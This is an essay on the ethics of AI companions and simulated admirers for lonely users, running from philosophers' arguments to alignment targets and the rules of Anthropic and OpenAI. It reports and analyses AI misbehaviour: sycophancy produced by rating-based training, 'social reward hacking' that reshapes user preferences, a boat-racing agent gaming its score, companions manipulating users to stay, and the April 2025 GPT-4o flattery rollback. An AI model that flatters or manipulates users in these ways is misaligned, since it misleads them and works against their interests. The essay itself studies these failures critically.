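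These numbers are invented, and the 10 may be too high. The trials described earlier found that the comfort didn't build up over time, so an artificial partner might be worth much less over several years than it seems to be in the first week. If it were worth only 1, even the user with a 2 per cent chance would gain nothing. The evidence on whether companions keep people away from each other is mixed, and q could be higher than p for some users, for instance if talking to a companion made them less shy.

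The benefit and the loss probably increase together. In *Robots and sexual ethics*, Earp and Grunt-Mejer find a related problem in Jecker's proposal. Jecker says that robots are only toys when she answers the objection that sex with them simulates rape, but she also wants them to support something like a relationship, and the better they do that, the less they resemble toys. Similarly, an artificial partner good enough to fill Joan's lonely evenings may also keep her at home on evenings when she would otherwise go out. A developer could weaken this link by having the partner encourage her to go to the folk club, but it would then be encouraging a customer to spend less time with its product.

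Comparing the app with doing nothing also makes it look better than it is, because Joan could use the time to improve her chances. If joining a walking group raised her chance of finding a partner from 2 to 5 per cent, it would be worth 3, less than the app, but if it raised her chance from 40 to 55 per cent, it would be worth 15. She could also use the app and go to the group on different evenings.

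### How sure is "never"?

Jecker (2021) is sympathetic to Mary, the main example in *Sociable Robots for Later Life*, but may give up on her too early. Mary is 82, lives alone, and can't speak coherently or move her right side after a stroke. Her husband, who had cared for her, has died, and her doctor has prescribed an antidepressant. Jecker compares a robot that would help Mary wash and dress with one that would also be her friend and one that would be her lover as well, and suggests trying the third, partly because Mary's isolation is "unlikely to abate".

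But Mary applied for a robot only two months after her stroke and one month after her husband died. She is depressed, and many stroke patients are still recovering some speech at that stage. Jecker may be right about her prospects, and a robot might comfort her in the meantime, but it is too early to conclude that she will never be close to anyone again.

Lonely people often have to estimate their own chances of having the real thing, with little to go on. If Joan has been single for ten years but has asked nobody out for eight of them, those eight years give her little evidence of what would happen if she did. Danaher's list of things that exclude people from sex includes shyness and excessive romantic idealism as well as other people's prejudices, and Liberman adds living somewhere remote. Many of these can change. *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?*, a study of YouTube comments,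 found people defending AI companions by describing isolation after migration, a lifetime of exclusion for being neurodivergent, or a relationship they couldn't safely leave. The study could not check these accounts. If they are accurate, a companion may well have been the best thing available at the time, but a recent migrant's isolation is little guide to what her life will be like in five years.

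Young people have even less evidence that they could never have the real thing. A fifteen-year-old boy who has never had a girlfriend has learned almost nothing about whether he will have a partner at thirty, when he will look different and know different people. An eighty-two-year-old has fewer years left in which things could change, so Jecker's argument is stronger because she focuses on older people. It is weaker when a company applies it to teenagers, who make up most of the players of Status.

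Suppose Joan believes that her chance of getting the real thing is 2 per cent but suspects that it might be 40, and that the app would halve it either way. If the real thing is worth 100 to her and the app is worth 10, she should use the app unless the probability that the higher figure is right exceeds about 47 per cent. If the app is worth only 3, that threshold falls to about 10 per cent. So the less a user gets out of a companion, the more it matters whether she has judged her prospects correctly.

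A low estimate can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose Joan has a 20 per cent chance of finding a partner if she goes out every week and a 1 per cent chance if she stays at home. If she thinks it's hopeless, she stays at home, and 1 per cent is then correct. Starting from there, she gains 10 from the app and loses at most 1, so it looks worthwhile. Compared with going out, however, she gains 10 and loses 19. The p in the inequality should therefore be her chance if she made a reasonable effort. But if the unpleasantness of a year of awkward evenings came to more than 9, she would be better off at home with the app, and she is probably the best judge of how much she hates them.

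A company that sells artificial partners gains when its customers think their chances of finding a human partner are poor. It doesn't have to lie to them, because if Joan types that nobody will ever want her, a sycophantic companion may agree or tell her that she doesn't need anybody else. Jecker imagines someone worrying that the maker of his care robot designed it to keep him dependent and protect its market share. She answers that governments should regulate such robots and hold companies accountable. Dating services have the opposite incentive, since they do better if people are too hopeful, so Joan has reason to doubt what either kind of company tells her about her chances.

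If artificial partners were reserved for people who have no chance of a real one, somebody would have to decide who those people are. Liberman raises this problem for proposals to let sexually excluded people buy sex where it is otherwise illegal. She asks whether someone counts as excluded if he can find partners but none he likes, if he puts women off by being misogynistic, or if he hasn't tried. A company would face the same questions, and would also have to tell applicants when they qualified. Earp and Grunt-Mejer worry that promoting sex robots for older people could reinforce ageism by implying that those who don't keep up their youthful sexual stamina have lost something crucial. Telling someone he qualifies for an artificial partner would be much more insulting, because it would mean telling him that nobody will ever love him.

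### Thousands of fans or twenty listeners

It is much safer to predict that someone will never be famous than that they will never get affection or respect, since few people can have fame but most get affection and respect from somebody. Joan could work hard for years and still have almost no chance of gaining thousands of fans, so she would lose very little if an app lowered that chance.

This makes it hard to use the sexual-exclusion debate to argue that society should supply simulated status. Jecker asks for a minimum of the capabilities that a decent life requires, and having thousands of fans isn't part of any plausible minimum. Love might be, but far fewer people are permanently without a chance of love than of fame. The argument applies when someone can't have something that a decent life requires. Joan can't have fame, but nobody owes it to her, and although a partner matters a great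 deal, she may still be able to find one. The argument does apply to some people, such as someone who is severely ill and has outlived everyone close to her.

That is an objection to a duty to provide artificial admirers, but not a reason to forbid them. Sorell thinks sexual need is enough, without any appeal to dignity, to justify seeking relief by harmless means. Presumably wanting an hour of harmless pretend fame is also enough to justify seeking it.

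The imitation may still do harm if it replaces something more modest than what it imitates. Suppose Joan's chance of fame is one in a thousand and fame would be worth 100 to her. If she loses that chance completely, she loses 0.1 in expected value. But suppose she also has a 60 per cent chance of finding twenty people who enjoy hearing her sing, and finding them would be worth 60. If the artificial fans reduce that chance to 40 per cent because she stops going to the folk club, she loses another 12, which is more than the 10 she gets from the app. Considering only whether Joan could ever have been famous would miss nearly all of her loss.

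### Sour grapes

People also adjust what they want to what they think they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster examined this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A preference that changes in this way, without the person deciding to change it, is called an adaptive preference. Elster contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want what is available. He thought that people who adapt without noticing tend to disparage what they can't have, while people who do it on purpose tend to find more to like in what they can have. If Joan says that an artificial partner is good company, she may just be describing it. If she has started saying that all men are liars and she never wanted one anyway, it is more likely that her preferences have adapted without her noticing.

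Sen was worried about much worse deprivation. He argued that people who have been poor or mistreated for a long time often learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so their satisfaction is a bad measure of how they are doing. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. Widows were a notably deprived group there, yet hardly any of them said their health was poor or indifferent, compared with nearly half of the widowers. Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), used similar cases to argue that governments should ask what people are able to do and be, as well as whether they are content.

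Jecker borrows her list of capabilities from this tradition, so she can't treat a user's satisfaction as proof that a robot has given him what he lacked. Earp and Grunt-Mejer report that another of her critics, Alexander Boni-Saenz, thinks some people might find a robot a suitable replacement for human intimacy in old age, even if they wouldn't otherwise have preferred one. That could be a sensible response to having fewer options, or it could be what Sen described. A satisfaction survey would give the same results in both cases. A more useful test would be to offer the user a realistic way of meeting people, with transport and some help, and see whether he still preferred the robot.

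Adapting is often good for people, though. Nussbaum noted that most people drop their grander childhood ambitions, as she dropped her own wish to be the best opera singer in the world. If Joan stopped minding that she isn't famous, hardly anyone would think she had been wronged. It would be more worrying if she stopped wanting anyone to love her because she had wrongly decided that nobody could.

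Artificial admirers could hinder or encourage both kinds of adjustment. A million admiring bots might keep Joan wishing for fame when she would otherwise have let the wish go and enjoyed singing to twenty people. An artificial partner might lead her to give up too soon on finding a human one. Studies of companion apps have not shown whether either happens often.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, considered the most generous version of this offer before any such product existed. *Interpersonal Entanglement* (Yudkowsky, 2009) begins with a remark from an online chat that living in a volcano lair with catgirls would be a vast improvement for most of humanity. Yudkowsky agrees that any grand vision of the future should be at least that much fun, but he objects to the catgirls, by which he means romantic partners that aren't sentient.

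He argues that love is perhaps the most complicated thing people do, because it ties them to another mind, so they smile when the other smiles and wince when the other winces. If people direct their desire at something with no mind, the most complex pleasure in human life becomes, in his view, a single-player game. This objection doesn't rest on deception. He also imagines men and women retreating to artificial partners made to suit them and never dealing with each other again.

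Yudkowsky admits there is a real problem, since most men aren't what most women would ideally choose, and vice versa. He would rather make small psychological changes to both sexes, which he bets could remove 90 per cent of the needless frustration for large parts of the population. But he concedes that he can't quite argue that his wish for humanity to stay together "should be binding on someone who doesn't have it".

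The concession matters most for people with no prospect of a real love affair. Yudkowsky's objection is strong when a simulation would replace a love affair that someone has or could have. A person who will never have one has no such complexity to lose, so the objection gives her little reason to stay lonely except to benefit the species.

One of his readers asked him which was better for "the losers in the mating game", a nonsentient lover or involuntary celibacy. Another answered that celibacy might be worse but that both were pretty bad. A third replied that only someone who was doing well would think the difference was small. They were arguing about b, the value of the imitation. The third reader has a point, because a happily married person can easily underestimate what an artificial partner is worth to someone who eats alone every night. But Sen's example of the widows is a reason not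 to treat the lonely person's own answer as final either.

Other readers rejected the choice. They suggested an AI that gives dating advice or finds people a match, and one proposed artificial partners that would teach men to get on better with women. All of these would aim to improve people's chances of a real relationship. They would help a lot if someone is only shy or poorly placed to meet people, but much less if everyone they meet rejects them.

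One reader saw only two obvious choices, removing the human drive for status or filling the world with low-status beings such as catgirls, and much preferred the second. Yudkowsky had already said that wanting to live better than others is one of the few parts of human nature he would seriously consider eliminating. He saw that artificial inferiors might make people feel they belonged to an elite, but he doubted this would work, because the brain may put things that aren't people in a separate category, and people may then not compete with them.

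A later reader compared artificial partners to pornography, which he thought was sad when it was all someone had but fine alongside a happy relationship. By that standard, only the people who need an artificial partner least could use one without being pitied. But the lonely user's life is sad mostly because he has nobody, and he would still have nobody if a company took the software away.

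## Which of a user's preferences should an aligned AI respect?

When Joan asks an app for a devoted partner and adoring fans, its developer has to judge what she wants. The app could go by her words, her habits, or what she would choose after thinking it over, and these can call for different products. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, set out six possible targets for AI alignment in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020).

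### Six answers to one request

Suppose Joan uploads a recording in which she sings flat for most of the second verse. She asks her artificial fans what they think and mentions that she will sing the song in a competition on Saturday.

| The AI follows her | Meaning | The reply Joan would probably get |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she literally tells it to do | Raptures, since she asked for fans who adore her singing |
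| Intentions | What she means by what she says | Depends on whether she is playing or wants a verdict |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | Raptures, if she stays longer when the fans rave |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and knew the facts | A warning about the second verse |
| Interests | What is objectively good for her | A tactful warning, and perhaps advice to go to bed |
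| Values | What the AI morally ought to do, as she or her society sees it | Probably the truth, because Joan may rely on the answer |

Researchers largely agree that an AI shouldn't take instructions too literally. Gabriel gives the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an AI trained to maximise its score circled indefinitely instead of finishing the race. An app that maximised adoration could go wrong in a similar way, by giving Joan fans who adore even a recording of her vacuum cleaner.

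An app that understood her intentions would avoid this. Joan's mention of the competition suggests she wants a verdict. If she had uploaded the song as Delphine, her invented pop star, she would probably have wanted a game. If the app couldn't tell, it could ask. But intentions can rest on mistakes. Joan might sincerely want fans who praise everything because she wrongly believes constant praise will improve her voice.

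A person's revealed preferences are what their choices suggest they want. They are convenient for developers, who can collect them without asking users, but many motives can explain the same behaviour. Joan's behaviour also doesn't show what she would choose if she had options she never gets, such as twenty human listeners instead of a million bots. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that a person may click on something that neither benefits them nor reflects their values.

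A person's informed preferences are what they would want if they knew everything relevant, so they correct for the person's mistaken beliefs. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi imagines Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, although only medicine A would work. Ron wants B only because he thinks it will cure him, so giving him A serves what he really wants. Joan's case is harder because nobody can look up her informed preferences. Harsanyi concedes that anyone estimating another person's informed preferences has to rely on their own information, which may be wrong. The app developer's estimate of Joan's informed preferences will therefore include the developer's mistakes about her.

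An AI that served Joan's interests would aim at things like health, relationships and a sense of self-worth, regardless of what she asked for. Gabriel thinks people disagree about these less than philosophers disagree about what it is rational to want. But something can be in Joan's interest without her being entitled to it. If the app faked her play counts and a festival then booked her, she might benefit greatly, but Maeve or some other singer would lose a fair chance at the slot. Gabriel adds values to the list partly for this reason. A set of values can also combine the other targets, for example by letting Joan direct the AI as she likes unless this harms someone.

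The difficulty with values is deciding whose to use. One developer might think all artificial love is degrading, and another that adults should have whatever they like. Gabriel looks for a fair way to choose principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept, rather than trying to settle such disputes by finding the true morality.

Under all six targets, the crowd may cheer if Joan is playing Delphine for half an hour, knows that the crowd is software and is happy with how she spends her evenings. The targets conflict when she might act on the praise, when she regrets the time she spends on it, or when it leaves somebody else worse off.

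### Why training favours the feeling

Developers often train chatbots by asking people which of two replies is better, training a second program to predict their answers, and adjusting the chatbot to score highly with that program. If the ratings come from users like Joan, they mostly measure how a reply feels to read. Joan knows at once whether she enjoyed hearing that her last note was heavenly. But whether anyone admires her depends on what other people think, and she may not find out until Saturday whether she deserves it. Her ratings therefore contain plenty of information about whether she feels admired, but very little about whether she is admired or deserves to be.

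The mathematics can make this worse. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe a model of choice that is common in machine learning, which makes the probability of choosing an option c proportional to

e^(β × U(c)),

where U is how much the person values the option and β is how reliably they choose what they value most. Suppose Joan sees a raving reply and an honest one each evening and picks the rave 73 times out of 100. With β set at 1, those odds mean that she values raves about one unit more than honesty, since e is about 2.7 and so is 73 divided by 27. If developers then trained the app simply to produce the higher-scoring reply, it would rave every evening, including the 27 on which she would have picked honesty.

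The model also treats poor choices as random noise. If Joan mostly picks raves when she is tired or has just lost a competition, her mistakes are all of the same kind, and the software will count them as her taste. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people's poor choices are systematic in this way. They suggest a system could learn different preferences for different contexts, so Joan might have one setting for practice and another for play.

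Many users find gushing chatbots irritating, so training on their ratings should make gushing less common. It might instead produce a simulated fan who criticises one note and adores all the others, because the small criticism makes the adoration easier to believe. Such a fan could mislead Joan more than one who loved everything.

Developers can reduce the bias by changing whom they ask, what they ask and when. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that companies often ask raters whether a reply is truthful or harmless, rather than whether they enjoy it. A developer could pay singing teachers to check whether the fans' comments are accurate. It could also ask Joan to rate Wednesday's comments on Sunday, after she has seen the judges' marks. These checks would take longer and cost more, and if the ratings favoured comments that made Joan leave the app to practise, the company would have to accept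 less use of its product.

### Wanting to be above somebody

Some people want to be admired and also want others to be admired less. Stuart Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates a principle from his book *Human Compatible* (2019), that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. Russell adds that the machine should be uncertain about what those preferences are. Satisfying human preferences seems to include satisfying a user's wish to see a rival fail.

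Harsanyi argued in the 1970s that preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice should not count towards the good of society, even if they are fully informed. He thought our duties to others come from general goodwill towards people. This goodwill would have to extend to Maeve as well as Joan, so it could never oblige anyone to help Joan hurt Maeve out of ill will.

According to BLTC Research's *Preference*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought instead that only personal preferences, about what I do or get, should count, and not external preferences, about what other people do or get. In his example, a white applicant to a law school that excludes black students might favour the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin said that counting external preferences would be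 a kind of double counting, since how well someone fared would depend partly on how much others liked them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring these preferences undercounts the people who hold them. Dworkin's better argument is that a system that gives everyone's preferences equal weight can't be neutral towards the preference that some people should count for less.

The political theorist Robert Goodin calls this kind of filtering "laundering" preferences. It is harder to apply to envy and pride, which Russell discusses in *Human Compatible*. With Joan and Maeve in place of his characters, let J be Joan's own well-being and M be Maeve's. Let c be how much Joan cares about Maeve, e how envious she is, and p how much pride she takes in being ahead. Joan's overall satisfaction is then

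J + cM − e(M − J) + p(J − M) = (1 + e + p)J + (c − e − p)M.

If c is 0.3 and both e and p are 0.2, this comes to 1.4J − 0.1M. If Maeve's life improved by 10, Joan's satisfaction would fall by 1. Without the envy and pride, it would rise by 3. Envy and pride thus have the same effect as malice, even in someone who cares about her rival. Harsanyi's list includes envy but not pride, which is awkward because the two have the same effect in the equation.

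An AI could launder Joan's preferences by setting e and p to zero. That would leave J + 0.3M, which still includes her concern for Maeve. Dworkin would remove the 0.3M as well, because even a kind wish for someone else is an external preference. But Harsanyi and Dworkin were writing about how a society should weigh many people's wishes. Joan's app serves only Joan, so double counting is not much of a worry. Harsanyi's point about goodwill still applies, since no app has a duty to help Joan hurt Maeve.

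Laundering would remove Joan's wish for admiration only if that wish belongs under pride and not under her own well-being. Dworkin's distinction doesn't help much here, because admiration is something Joan gets but also something other people do. A better approach is to ask what she would choose. Suppose she could have one of three evenings at the folk club:

- **Evening A:** Twenty people admire Joan and twenty admire Maeve.
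- **Evening B:** Twenty people admire Joan and five admire Maeve.
- **Evening C:** Fifteen people admire Joan and nobody admires Maeve.

If Joan doesn't care whether she gets A or B, she wants admiration but not rank. If she prefers B, she also wants to be ahead. If she prefers C to A, she would give up five admirers for a bigger lead.

Even then, Joan may not be spiteful. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) defines spite as wanting, for its own sake, to frustrate what others want. If Joan only wanted to be ahead, she would still enjoy evening C even if Maeve lost interest in singing and was glad to have nobody listening. If Joan were spiteful, that change in Maeve would take away most of her pleasure.

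So wanting to be admired is a different kind of preference from wanting others to be lower, though the two often occur together. Joan probably compares herself with other people, as most of us do, but an AI could help her improve or find listeners without taking a position on her feelings about Maeve. It should be more reluctant to help her get ahead by spreading a rumour that Maeve mimes.

Simulated status also weakens the case for laundering preferences. If Joan wants to be above other people and the app puts only nonsentient software below her, there is no victim, so Harsanyi's main reason for ignoring her wish no longer applies. The desire may still be ugly, and satisfying it every night might strengthen it. If Joan asked for a character with Maeve's name and face who fails an audition every evening, the real Maeve would have good reason to object, and a company could reasonably refuse.

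### Who may correct Joan's goals?

The writer who argued in 2010 that nobody can recreate the feeling of status without the ranking also objected to correcting people's goals. Some people value status for its own sake, the writer argued, and telling them that they really want something else, which status would help them get, denies that they have this value. Researchers who hope to build a "friendly" AI, one that safely serves human goals, usually say that the AI's most basic goals must not change. The writer thought the same should apply to people's goals. If the AI's basic goal is to preserve what people value, there is little point in keeping that goal fixed while correcting the values it is meant to preserve. By that standard, an AI that corrected people's basic goals before preserving them would be unfriendly. The writer also asked how an AI could tell that some of those goals weren't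 really basic.

One reader replied that an AI shouldn't consider a wish in isolation, because what Joan would count as satisfying her wish for fans depends on everything else she cares about. The writer answered that if one value is a problem on its own, adding many more doesn't make the problem easier. The reader seems right that the wish needs context, since Joan presumably wouldn't want fans if it meant losing her friends. But an AI would still have to weigh the wish for status against her other wishes, and some people might put status first.

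Harsanyi's idea of informed preferences is a better reply, because it corrects mistaken beliefs and leaves basic goals alone. If Joan wants a million bots because she thinks festival organisers will be impressed, the wish should disappear when she learns that they won't be. But if she wants applause for its own sake, no fact about organisers will change her mind. This gives the writer a rough way of telling basic goals from wishes that rest on mistaken beliefs.

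Harsanyi strictly limits what an outsider may correct. In his example, Peter could become a mathematician or a historian and chooses history. Others are entitled to think Peter has misjudged his abilities or the job market, but not to say he chose wrongly because mathematics is a nobler subject, if its nobility doesn't matter to him. Similarly, an honest AI could tell Joan that her voice is unlikely to win competitions, but it should not tell her that fame is a shallow thing to want.

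Harsanyi also expected that informed people would mostly reject the imitation. He thought we want real love and respect and don't want to live in "a fool's paradise", even if we could never tell the difference. This is a generalisation, though, and Joan may be an exception. It also applies less to a user who knows her fans are software and so isn't fooled.

A person can also object to their own desires. Philosophers call a desire about one's other desires a second-order desire. Someone addicted to a drug may decide after careful thought that he would be better off without it, but take it again that evening. Harsanyi thinks we should accept the addict's considered judgement as his real preference, especially if the addict has asked a doctor for help. If the addict decides just as carefully that he is better off continuing, we should accept that too.

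The philosopher Richard Brandt had proposed a different test, which counts a desire as rational if it survives repeated and vivid reminders of the facts. Harsanyi objected that an addict's craving might survive any number of reminders, and that this was no reason for the addict to stop trying to get rid of it. Similarly, Joan might know perfectly well that nobody is there, still crave applause every night, and wish she didn't.

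If she tells the app at lunchtime to shut her fans down at ten, then pleads for another hour when ten o'clock comes, an app that refuses is keeping to a limit she set herself, not correcting her goals from outside. The writer's objection is therefore strongest against an AI that changes people's goals without their agreement. But second thoughts aren't always wiser. If Joan's parents taught her that wanting applause is vain, she might feel guilty about a harmless half-hour of pretending to be Delphine, and an app that helped her give it up would be enforcing their opinion.

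### When the product changes what people want

All these approaches are harder to apply if the app itself changes Joan's preferences. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that alignment research usually treats a user's goals as stable and formed independently of the AI. In a long relationship, the AI can influence both what the user wants and how she rates what she gets. They call it "social reward hacking" when an AI uses social cues to shape a user in ways that increase its short-term reward, such as longer conversations or better ratings, but harm her long-term well-being.

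Suppose that in January, 80 per cent of Joan's wish for an audience is for human listeners and 20 per cent is for bots. The app supplies only bots, so it satisfies 20 per cent of that wish. By June, after many evenings of hearing that the folk club doesn't understand her, her wish is 30 per cent for people and 70 per cent for bots. The app now satisfies 70 per cent of it, although the bots are no better than before and she has no more human listeners. A developer who measured only satisfied preferences would count this change as a great success.

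Joan might have been horrified by this in January but might be content with it by June. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that any formula can settle which view should count. Serving only her current preferences rewards the app for having changed them. Averaging her preferences over her whole life requires weights for her past, present and future selves, and there is no obvious way to choose those weights.

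An AI couldn't solve this problem by never changing anyone's preferences. A wife can teach her husband to like opera, and singing lessons would change what Joan hears in a recording. How a preference changes matters more than whether it does. Kirk and colleagues want systems that help people notice patterns they would reject if they knew about them. Somebody could show Joan that the app had criticised the folk club on 40 evenings and that she had gone there less after each one. If she then said she was glad to have left, that would be some reason to respect her preference, though by June the app has partly shaped her judgement.

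Flattery can emerge as a by-product of training a system to win approval, and Kirk and colleagues don't claim that companies always intend it. But they quote Replika's chief executive describing the appeal of something that is "always there for you, that never criticises you", which suggests that at least some of the flattery is deliberate.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. They think people construct preferences from deeper values, and that an assistant should follow standards for its role, which everyone affected should help decide. They say a good assistant admits it isn't sure what its user wants, and helps her make hard choices without pretending to know the best answer. It gives her values priority over her passing requests, lets those values develop without manipulating them, and respects other people.

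Appealing to the standards of a role works well when the role is familiar. A good singing teacher would tell Joan about the second verse, and a good audience in a game would cheer. It is less helpful for artificial lovers and fans, because people have had thousands of years to work out what makes a good teacher but only a few to think about software that simulates adoration. One developer might compare an AI partner to a spouse, who should sometimes disagree, and another to a character in a romantic novel, who needn't. Until people agree on the role, those who appeal to its standards will mostly be restating their disagreement.

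### Paternalism and manipulation

Some alignment researchers complain that their field has concentrated on preventing harm and could produce systems that are safe but do people little good. They want AI to also help people flourish. This goal is close to Gabriel's fifth target, a person's interests, and has the same drawback, because an AI that aims at Joan's flourishing may put its judgment of what is good for her ahead of her own.

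Harsanyi distinguished preventing people from harming themselves, which he called positive paternalism, from refusing to help them do it, which he called negative paternalism. He thought forcible prevention was justified only if the behaviour would do the person intolerable damage or seriously harm innocent bystanders, but that refusing to help was generally acceptable. He said he had no obligation to buy an alcoholic another drink, even though he had no right to forcibly stop him from drinking.

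By this standard, a company may refuse to make adoring fans for Joan, because she can look for them elsewhere. But if nearly everyone used the same two or three assistants and all of them refused, she would have almost nowhere else to find them, so the refusals would have much the same effect as a ban. One person's refusal to buy a drink doesn't have that effect. Harsanyi's permission to refuse is therefore weaker for the largest companies than for a small one, at least where the product does little harm.

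Unlike both kinds of paternalism, manipulation bypasses the person's judgement. A company could manipulate Joan for its own benefit, by giving her a simulated partner who sobs when she logs off. It could also manipulate her for her benefit, by secretly making her fans duller each week until she drifted back to the folk club. The second plan is kinder, but Joan would have good reason to be angry if she found out, because the company could have told her it thought she would be happier at the club and given her the chance to disagree.

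Covert steering may also fail to achieve its own aim. Goodin observes that some things benefit people only if they see the point for themselves. A friendship isn't very convincing if the two people reconciled because a mother or a lawyer advised it. The dull fans might get Joan to go to the folk club, but they can't make her care about the people there.

For adults, the best kind of help is probably open and easy to refuse, such as a time limit that Joan sets herself or an honest answer when she asks whether she is any good. Some paternalism would be annoying, especially from a general assistant that lectured people about loneliness whenever they wanted a love scene. But with companion apps, manipulation seems the greater danger, because a company that earns money from Joan's time has a strong incentive to keep her using the app even when stopping would be better for her.

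Children are a different case. Harsanyi's insistence that people's own preferences should decide what is good for them applies to mentally competent adults. A fourteen-year-old's informed preferences are also harder to work out, because what she would want if she knew more depends partly on things she will learn only by growing up, and the app may influence what kind of adult she becomes. Adults already overrule children about bedtimes and school, often to protect choices the children will have later.

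Kirk and colleagues cite research that links overpraise with a risk of narcissism in children. This is only weak evidence about artificial fans, because the research studied parents who overvalued their children, and a parent's opinion probably matters much more to a child than a bot's. Still, most players of Status are girls between 13 and 18. Many people that age are still learning what they are good at and whose opinion to trust, and an audience designed to keep them playing is a poor guide to either.

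Adults don't need to forbid pretend fame. Children have long sung into hairbrushes for imaginary crowds, and a game in which a child plays an invented star isn't very different if it has a clear ending. The case for overruling a child is much stronger when an artificial admirer remembers her, praises her real looks or talent, and asks her not to leave. Parents can set some limits, but they rarely see the conversations, so a developer that knows it has young users shouldn't leave the whole decision to parents, and even less to the preferences children reveal by playing.

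## What do developers' rules and the law now allow?

Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest AI developers, publish rules for their models that discourage flattery but allow a wide range of fiction. Legislators have focused on suicide, children and whether users know they are talking to software. The main laws therefore let a company give an adult like Joan artificial fans, though some limit how it does so.

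### What Anthropic tells Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026 and used in training, tells Claude not to flatter people or encourage them to use or rely on it more than is good for them. Reliance is fine if the person would endorse it on reflection, as someone who asks for code but doesn't want to learn programming might. Claude can also give emotional support while showing that it cares whether the person has other support. By this standard, Joan can rely on Claude to transpose her songs. Whether she can rely on it for her whole love life depends on whether she would endorse that on reflection.

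Claude's honesty rules are stricter than ordinary manners. It shouldn't tell even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing present, so it shouldn't tell Joan that her second verse was lovely if it was flat. It can choose what to emphasise, and might start with the long note near the end. But the rules apply to sincere statements, so role-play that the user has set up doesn't count as lying. Claude can play a stadium crowd cheering for Delphine, though it should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. If Joan uploaded a real recording mid-game, Claude would have to work out whether she was still playing.

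Anthropic admits in the constitution that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. The company later studied 37,657 conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance about their lives, and reports that more than three-quarters were about health, careers, relationships or money. An automatic classifier measured sycophancy by checking whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of the conversations, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). These people wanted advice, whereas someone who wants a lover, like Vera with her customised Claude, is already asking for something closer to flattery.

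### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* and organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

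In the most relevant passage, quoted at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that privately decides what somebody really wants. The model should consider how the user might react to new information or a chance to think, and can raise this with her. It shouldn't treat its guess about her eventual decision as one she has already made. So it could ask Joan whether she wants to hear about the second verse before Saturday's competition, but it couldn't secretly make her fans duller to get her out of the house.

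Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and are little help with difficult cases. Joan's request is a difficult case because she has asked for immediate approval.

Joan's order would probably be within OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's chain of command puts its own fixed rules first, then developers' instructions, then users', and then defaults that apply when nobody has asked for anything else. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists avoiding sycophancy among the defaults. It says a user who asks for a roasting should generally get one, despite a default against abuse. The same reasoning would let Joan ask for adoration. She would have to ask openly, though, because OpenAI wants explicit instructions before a model departs from truthfulness. A model that drifted from honest comments into gushing praise because she seemed to enjoy it would be breaking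 the rules.

OpenAI also promises to train its models for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". For example, under the Spec's October 2025 version, the model shouldn't push a free-plan user who is short of money to upgrade (OpenAI, 2025). But that version named only the revenue of OpenAI and other language model providers, and didn't mention an app developer who builds on the model and tells the app's characters to sell packs of gems. Other rules, such as the one against manipulation, would have to restrain those characters.

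The same version gave developers broad latitude, on the theory that customers will leave those who restrict them too much. That is reasonable when an app refuses to discuss a topic such as football. But competition may encourage flattery, since many people prefer the sycophantic chatbot when they can compare. The Spec also covers only the model's behaviour, so the app's developer alone could decide whether to add an energy bar or a notification that Joan's fans miss her.

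To discourage dependence, OpenAI changed ChatGPT in October 2025 to notice when someone treats it as a main source of emotional support and to encourage contact with real people, according to Search Engine Journal. OpenAI said the change cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent. That figure comes from the company's own tests, which measured what the chatbot wrote but not whether users went on to contact other people.

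OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced extra protections for users aged 13 to 17, including a principle that ChatGPT should avoid immersive romantic role-play with them. That principle leaves open whether ChatGPT can play a teenager's fans.

### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI has already given sincere-sounding admiration to a very large number of people by accident. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. In *OpenAI says its GPT-4o update could be ‘uncomfortable, unsettling, and cause distress’*, Peters quotes the company describing the new personality as "overly flattering or agreeable".

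OpenAI first explained that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also thought that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations might sometimes have made the sycophancy worse.

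Before OpenAI released the update, automatic tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead. It later decided that the testers had been right and that sycophancy should be able to block a release.

People noticed this update because it was so crude. A model that was only somewhat too kind might have stayed in use for months. To catch such a model, a developer needs a way to decide how much praise is too much.

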